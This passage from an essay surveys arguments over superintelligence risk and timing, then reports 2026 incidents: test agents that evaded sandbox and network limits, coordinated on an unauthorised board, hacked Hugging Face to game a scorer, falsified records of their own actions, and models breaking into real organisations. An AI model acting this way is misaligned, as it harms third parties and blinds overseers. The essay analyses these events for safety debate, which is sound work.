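*AI as Normal Technology* dismisses superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea confuses intelligence with power, the ability to change the world. People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they could not level a mountain or cure an infection because they lacked the tools and institutions. So Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about how clever an AI system is than about what people let it do. A company might let an AI bookkeeper draft payments but require a human signature on anything above £500.

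This is sensible advice for today's AI systems. It is less reassuring for a much more capable one, because intelligence can turn into power given time, as it did when people invented their tools by thinking. A company whose rivals have dropped the £500 limit will be tempted to drop its own. A system that is good at finding flaws in software may get access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

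### Resilience and restriction

Resilience means limiting damage and recovering from it, whoever causes it. Suppose a government fears that someone will use an AI model to design a dangerous virus. It could allow only a few companies to hold such models, but this stops working once a copy leaks, and it gives those companies a lot of power. Or it could require every laboratory that sells made-to-order DNA to check its orders for dangerous sequences, which also works against someone who didn't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the second kind of measure.

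In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* responded to a writer who considers AI's economic effects normal so far but thinks its cyber and biological risks justify "extraordinary" measures, including limits on what companies may release. The paper sets out the costs of such measures and discusses ways to build resilience without them. It admits that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. This is a serious practical problem because these defences need funding to work.

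Resilience also works much better against a global catastrophe than against an existential one, from which nobody could recover. Supporters of a ban can therefore agree with nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about resilience and still think it isn't enough.

The normal-technology view also does not rule out all regulation. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the argument does not extend to laws against the harms of present AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

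### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, is more dismissive of the danger. He thinks large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text and lack lasting memory, the ability to plan, and a good grasp of the physical world. The recent advances in mathematics that Christiano describes suggest models can do some kinds of work without these. LeCun also expects machines to surpass people eventually by another route, and has founded a company to pursue it, so his objection is mostly about timing.

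LeCun's other main objection applies to any route to superhuman AI. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Zador and LeCun, 2019) argues that the urge to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals, not from intelligence, so machines won't have it unless somebody builds it in. This is a good answer to the fear of a machine that craves power, but it doesn't address Russell's example of the coffee robot, which can resist shutdown without any such urge.

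LeCun replies that engineers can build limits into a machine's objectives and refine them over time, much as they made jet engines extremely safe over decades. Engineers could examine the jet engines that failed and ground the rest, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone could do this with a machine able to overpower humanity.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people or helps large firms

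Some critics object to the effects of talking about extinction, whatever its probability. The philosopher David Thorstad, a guest on Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, wants people to focus on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism instead of speculative futures. ExpertFile's *Arguments against the singularity* (2024) reports that he is also concerned about nearer-term problems with AI, including deepfakes and election interference.

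Attention and money are limited, so it is reasonable to worry that concern about existential risk crowds out concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but they remained more concerned about immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion, so legislators with little time could still neglect one problem for the other. Critics can also overstate present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes and concluded in *At a glance* that "Political Misinformation is not an AI Problem."

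Critics charge that large firms want regulation because it would hurt their smaller rivals more. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford a $10 million safety test that would ruin a start-up with $20 million in the bank. In 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for such rules. The forum post *AI regulation is unsafe* argues more generally that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense.

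AI companies may profit from warnings about AI, which is a good reason to read any proposed licensing law carefully. But it is weak evidence that the danger is imaginary, since a profitable warning can still be true. The profit motive also explains support for licensing better than support for a ban on superintelligence, which would stop the largest firms from building the product they most want to build.

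### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the claim that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down instead:

- Good ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.
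- The slowest step can hold up a whole process, however fast the other steps become.
- Energy, materials and the laws of physics limit how far computers can improve.
- Performance often grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power brought only steady, linear gains in chess ratings.

The chess example is weaker than it looks. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a chess rating is a logarithm of playing strength. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right scale for intelligence.

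Thorstad then argues that the leading philosophical defences of an explosion, by Chalmers and Bostrom, do not overcome these doubts. Chalmers relies on the premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If ideas get harder to find, that premise needs a lot of support.

It seems fair to put the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion. But Thorstad's reasons don't rule one out, because AI systems that do research might improve faster than new ideas get harder to find.

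### The number that decides whether progress speeds up

Economists compare these two rates using *r*, the number of times AI ability doubles each time cumulative research doubles. "Ability" here usually refers to efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

Suppose AI does all the research and *r* is 2, meaning that ability doubles twice each time cumulative research doubles. Ability then doubles once each time cumulative research grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But AI does research twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 1.41 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.71 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. The final column below assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

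| *r* | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time needed, relative to the last doubling | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 39 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 months |
| 1.07 | 1.91 | 0.96 | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3 months |

Progress therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. When *r* is 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, since something would stop the process first.

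The formula assumes that AI does all the research, that twice as much AI labour gets twice as much research done, and that *r* stays the same. It also holds computing power fixed. Buying more chips would add to progress even if *r* were below 1. But researchers need chips for experiments and training new models as well as for running AI researchers. If chips run short, cleverer AI researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

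*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates *r* at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by that of research staff (0.86). The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data fit a slowdown about as well as an explosion. The other central estimates it lists range from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models.

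Tadepalli thinks an explosion also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough. If AI becomes very efficient at some tasks but cannot do others, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work. Both requirements were met in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for his inputs and on a model that leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where it improved slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest.

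### Why the length of each round matters

AI improves in rounds, though mathematical models like these represent improvement as continuous. In each round, a company designs a system, trains it, and uses it to help design the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and he shows that ability can grow to infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

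Suppose *r* is 2, each round doubles ability, and no round can take less than three months. The first five doublings follow the table, shortening from 12 months to 3, and every later doubling takes 3 months. Ability then grows 16-fold a year for as long as the assumptions hold, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely, so he expects any explosion to settle into a steady pace like this and eventually level off.

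Ord still does not support the normal-technology view. He notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year, and safety research and governments might not keep up. He thinks dangers of this kind could be strong reasons against pursuing recursive self-improvement at all.

### The evidence from 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only overall shares, so outsiders can't check the ratings task by task.

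The increase is remarkable, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more AI participation in research doesn't by itself show sustained self-improvement. By a rough calculation, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and staff spent all the time they saved on the other 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). This may help explain why Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR estimates a larger speed-up, roughly twofold, though its range goes down to 1.3. Even a doubling would be a one-off gain unless the pace kept rising.

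Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether it will keep rising. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and they put *r* at about 1. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI training raises the score by about 4.5 points. The feedback can sustain itself only if those points also roughly double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point.

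Cunningham and colleagues think the actual figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came during those 16 points, their productivity rose 9% per point. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

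Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's, and in April the model Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), put the chance of an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. But when Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers, the agents did all the engineering, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two case studies are a small sample, though, and models are improving so quickly that the conclusion may not hold for long.

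Both sides may be partly right. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and making code run faster, but not at messier work. Hospitals and courts might then change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while AI companies advanced quickly. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because it is also fairly easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has succeeded.

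### Which observations would count against each side

The strongest evidence against the normal-technology view would be a company whose progress kept accelerating while its staff and chips stayed the same. Gains above 15% per point over several generations of models would also count against it, as would AI agents that regularly produced open-ended research good enough for experts to accept. The view would also be much weaker if hospitals or power companies handed important decisions to new AI systems within a year or two instead of decades.

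People who expect an explosion should lose confidence if Claude's share of the work rises from 26% to nearly all of it and Anthropic's progress hardly speeds up. They should also lose confidence if good measurements put *r* well below 1 inside the leading companies, or if progress slows whenever the supply of new chips slows. These results would not refute the whole case for a ban, which does not depend on an explosion.

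None of these observations would be conclusive. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about how growth continues, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Small errors also matter a lot when *r* is close to 1. Better data would still help. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people and chips. Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times.

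## The case for building superintelligence with care

Someone can accept that superintelligence is possible, that it may come soon and that it might kill everyone, and still want companies to build it, because not building it would do harm too. Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the worry, makes this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play avoids the danger, and instead compares humanity to a heart patient who will soon die without a risky operation.

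### What superintelligence could bring

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people's youthful health. If he is right, each year of delay means tens of millions of deaths that it could have prevented. He also thinks superintelligence could help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, so it might lower some risks of catastrophe while creating new ones.

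Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Some of these benefits don't require superintelligence. The philosopher Nicholas Agar imagines CanceRx, a program that would search patients' data for patterns in how different cancers respond to treatment. The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence would allow a specialised tool like this. The benefit to weigh against the risk is therefore only what superintelligence would add to such tools. That benefit might also come slowly, given the delays in medicine that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

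### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, people could expect to live about another 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

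The calculation counts only people alive today, which Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might be born later, and he leaves that for future work. The difference is enormous because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. He also says the 2026 paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

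In the next version of the model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting costs lives, because 2.5% of people (1 in 40) die each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as the best waiting times:

| Risk reduction per year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
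| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reductions are relative, so at 10% a year, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year. Long waits occur mostly when research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting is usually pointless if research is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast.

Bostrom's formula amounts to launching as soon as the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*). Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate before launch (0.025), *m*₁ is the annual death rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and *r* is the speed of safety progress (about 0.105 when the risk falls by 10% a year). The result is about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year who would have survived and benefited from an immediate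 launch.

The 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of waiting. It gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. In fact, 62 million people die each year, which is under 0.8% of the world's population. Using that rate in the formula lowers the risk at which to launch from 19% to about 6%. That threshold would rise again as today's population aged, but the best waiting times would still be much longer than those in the table whenever the initial risk is high.

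Other assumptions matter just as much. According to the table, people should launch at once if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. If they also care 3% less about each successive year, they should wait 29 years. But if life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today, they should again launch at once.

Bostrom's more realistic version separates the time before AGI from a possible pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, and people then launch with a risk of about 26%. The pause ends exactly when the assumed burst of progress ends, so we can learn little from its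 length unless we have independent reasons to expect a burst of that length.

Bostrom summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down just before they deploy it fully. He fears that an earlier pause could backfire. It might move research to less careful developers, or make people less willing to pause later, when a pause would help more. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, though he says any current lead is only a few months.

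The mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label is harsh, since Bostrom recommends a pause, but in many of his scenarios it would be best for AGI to arrive years earlier than it otherwise would.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to get richer. He supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, against about 2% in the United States historically, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. People can stop using it whenever they like and keep what they have gained. Jones admits that the risk figures are "completely made up", and he wants to show how the answer depends on them.

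A 1% annual risk of extinction compounds to about 33% over 40 years, because the chance of surviving all 40 years is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Over a century, the risk would be about 63%.

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. Using the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10%, but it also brings a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times consumption, an expected loss of 6% of consumption. Because the gain is larger, people should continue. As they get richer, however, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop once it is worth ten times their annual consumption.

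When they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether it takes someone from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. Economists also use utility functions in which each doubling adds less than the one before. The table compares log utility with one of these (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), using Jones's assumptions and counting death as zero.

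| Consumption | Wellbeing with log utility | Wellbeing with the steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 |

With log utility, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With the steeper curve, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%. The results differ because log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough gain in consumption can make up for almost any risk. With the steeper curve, even unlimited wealth would raise wellbeing only from 6 to 7, which is too little to justify a one-in-three chance of losing the 6.

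The answer also depends heavily on the annual risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, each year of AI brings an expected loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so people should stop at once even with log utility. I know of nobody who can measure the risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

Longer lives change the result much more than extra wealth does. In a second model, Jones replaces the annual risk of extinction with a single risk at the start. On the steeper curve, fast growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%. A lower death rate and a risk of extinction both affect people's chances of staying alive, so diminishing returns to wealth hardly matter when comparing them.

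The case for accepting a large risk depends mainly on medicine, but also on whether extra years of life keep their value. Bostrom tests a version in which later years count for less, but he assumes a gentle decline. Someone who would happily live to 150 but sees little point in living to 1,000 should accept less risk than he suggests.

Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's example of unlimited consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the death rate halves, because many future generations would also live longer.

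Jones also points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than his numbers allow. The model leaves out safety research as well, which could make it worth waiting before using the AI at all.

### Agar's argument that we can expect a solution

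The risk might be small enough that all of these calculations clearly favor building superintelligence. Agar (2016) argues in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* that we can reasonably expect to solve the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence does what people want.

Agar compares two kinds of unsolved problem. In 2016 nobody could build an electric car battery with a range of 600 kilometres, but battery designers had good reason to think they would manage it by continuing what they were already doing. Nobody could fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past either, and no research seemed to lead there. Planning charging stations for the better batteries would be sensible, but building dinosaur cages would make no sense. Agar puts the control problem in the same category as the batteries.

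Agar accepts that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that had decided to kill them. But he thinks it unlikely that one will form that goal, because the first AI agents will be clumsy. Suppose a program that studies the causes of cancer decides to give people cancer. It knows a great deal about tumours but little about people, so it tells everyone nearby to smoke and use sunbeds. Its operators notice and correct it. Agar expects many such chances to correct AI systems while they are still weak, much as parents correct children. He also expects AI systems to restrain one another. And he thinks the solution will come from AI research, so delaying the research would delay the solution too.

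Defenders of a delay can answer that a battery's range is easy to measure, whereas an AI system may behave well only because it recognises that someone is testing it. Agar also assumed that programmers could find and rewrite the faulty lines of code, but developers don't write a modern system's goals in code. Even if researchers are bound to solve the control problem eventually, the solution helps only if they find it before someone builds a machine that can overpower people. AI research could improve safety and still increase AI's abilities faster than it improves safety.

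The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not very clumsy. They also worked together as a swarm, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, so we can't count on AI systems to restrain one another. But people discovered the attack, the damage was limited, and developers got another chance, as Agar predicted. It is much less certain that they will keep getting such chances as the systems improve.

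Agar concedes that some risk will remain and compares it to the slightly higher risk of a heart attack during a morning jog. The comparison works only if the risk is tiny, because few people would go jogging if it gave them a one-in-ten chance of dying.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei used to think companies could manage the danger by investing enough in safety. In his September 2026 essay, he says this is no longer sufficient and that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make AI models more capable. His reasons are that AI has begun to help build its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack could have been far worse with a more capable system. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within six to twelve months.

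He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models, including during training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law or other rules get in the way.
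3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, which Amodei expects to be much harder.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment.

In Bostrom's simplest model, if the risk of extinction is 20% today, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 16%. With the actual death rate instead of Bostrom's 2.5%, lowering the risk to about 19% would be enough. So if Amodei is even roughly right about what two years could achieve, the delay is well worth it, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. It is harder to know whether the time would actually make AI safer.

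Other company heads responded warmly. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis supported the proposal too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent a system from escaping during testing, as OpenAI's agents did. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Agreeing that everyone should slow down requires very little of a company until the others slow down too.

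In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully people train, test and govern AI systems. This is a fair criticism of any model that treats the risk as a given number, including Jones's, but it doesn't establish how low the risk can go. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. TheZvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good practice and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence.

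### Knowing when safety work has caught up

Anyone who wants to build superintelligence with care needs a way to tell when it is safe enough to go ahead. The evaluators in Amodei's first step could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but they would find it much harder to tell if the company had run every test and the tests were not good enough.

One version of Bostrom's model includes safety tests, which he assumes are rather weak. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes a test 80% of the time, and a system with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. If developers think the two possibilities are equally likely and their system passes, the probability that they have the safer one rises only from 50% to 53%. Such tests can identify a terrible system, because it will keep failing, but they are poor at distinguishing a tolerable risk from an intolerable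 one.

Even this may be optimistic, because in the model a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail tests. A system waiting to make Bostrom's "treacherous turn" might pass more reliably than a safe but clumsy one. Developers would then need evidence that doesn't depend on the system's behaviour, such as a good understanding of its internal workings. Amodei wants companies to use the extra time partly for research on those workings.

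Without such evidence, people who agree that developers should wait until it is safe enough can still disagree about when that is. A company under commercial pressure will be inclined to decide that it is safe enough, while a cautious regulator may never think so. Bostrom fears that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban, but the same uncertainty makes the risk of a company going ahead too soon just as worrying.

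### Benefits to people who didn't choose the gamble

Bostrom's heart patient can refuse the operation, but nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. The operation also puts only the patient's life at risk.

Even people who agreed on the odds would also want different things. Suppose a successful launch would leave everyone with 100 years to live. If they care only about living longer, a sick 80-year-old with 8 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 92%, while a 10-year-old with 70 years left should accept no more than 30%. They would therefore disagree about a launch with a 50% risk. Bostrom allows that the 80-year-old may care more about her grandchildren than about her own extra years, but he thinks younger people's concern for their parents might roughly balance this.

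Bostrom also argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. This is plausible for the sick and the old if cures come quickly. It is less clear for poor people, who often wait many years for treatments that rich countries already have. They would bear the full risk from the first day, and Bostrom leaves aside most questions about how the gains would be shared.

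## Whether today's AI systems stay under human control

Agar expects people to correct AI systems while the systems are still weak, and Amodei wants extra time to do it. Both hopes depend on how well people control the systems they already have. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that AI agents being tested had acted against real organisations or people on the internet. People could still shut the agents down in every case, but some people noticed very late what the agents had done.

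When an agent does something its developers don't want, it may be pursuing an aim they never meant it to have. Or someone may have given it a bad task, or built the test so carelessly that even a well-behaved agent could do harm. An unintended aim calls for different training, but more careful testers can fix a bad task or a poorly built test.

Most of the evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it acts. When investigators say that an agent "believed" something, they are relying on that text.

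### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July some of them got around both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

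OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's security monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents got online.

METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would check how they got each flag. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, but within hours agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the research paper about ExploitGym and expected their methods to be checked. Fortune (2026) describes the attack as an attempt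 to steal the answers, but by METR's account the agents already had them.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, and they could have passed by handing in the flags they had.

METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. They believed that research into cheating would help everyone on the board, and they tended to help their peers. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that objected to harming real systems but dropped the objection when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

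About 7% of the agents in METR's data also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. All the examples METR found were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people. That is only mildly reassuring, because a false record misleads human readers equally.

Bad tasks clearly contributed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. However, the instructions explicitly told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

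OpenAI also ran the test badly. It had switched off safeguards that its public products have, and nobody was monitoring the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI had warnings. Agents first left notes for one another in May, and an internal team saw some of this behavior later that month. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the system and restarted its cybersecurity tests three days later.

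Neither of these failings explains why the agents were so ready to cheat. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the training had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common as the run went on. It blames four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend), persistence at tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. So a large part of the explanation seems to be that the agents had an unintended aim, which was to pass a test by almost any means. That aim is much narrower than a wish for power.

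METR acknowledges several limits to its account. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions with METR, and could remove confidential details, though METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the main model. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but could not rule them out.

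### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told in its instructions that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

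The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and it attacked the real one in four runs. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had written early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
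- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and it stopped.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and says it saw no model pursue a goal of its own. That seems fair for much of what happened, because the task was to break into something and the testers had told the model that nothing it could reach was real. Anthropic's description fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model carried on after recognising a real target. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 also fell short, since a person going to such lengths to publish the package would probably have realised that the site was real. Anthropic is judging its own product here, and has been discussing an independent review with METR.

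The research model was the newest of the three, so its decision to stop might be a sign of progress. But each model had a different scenario, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the comparison. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so similar incidents elsewhere could easily have gone unreported.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure what seven models could do at their best. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are less reliable than they look, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity,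 and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them.

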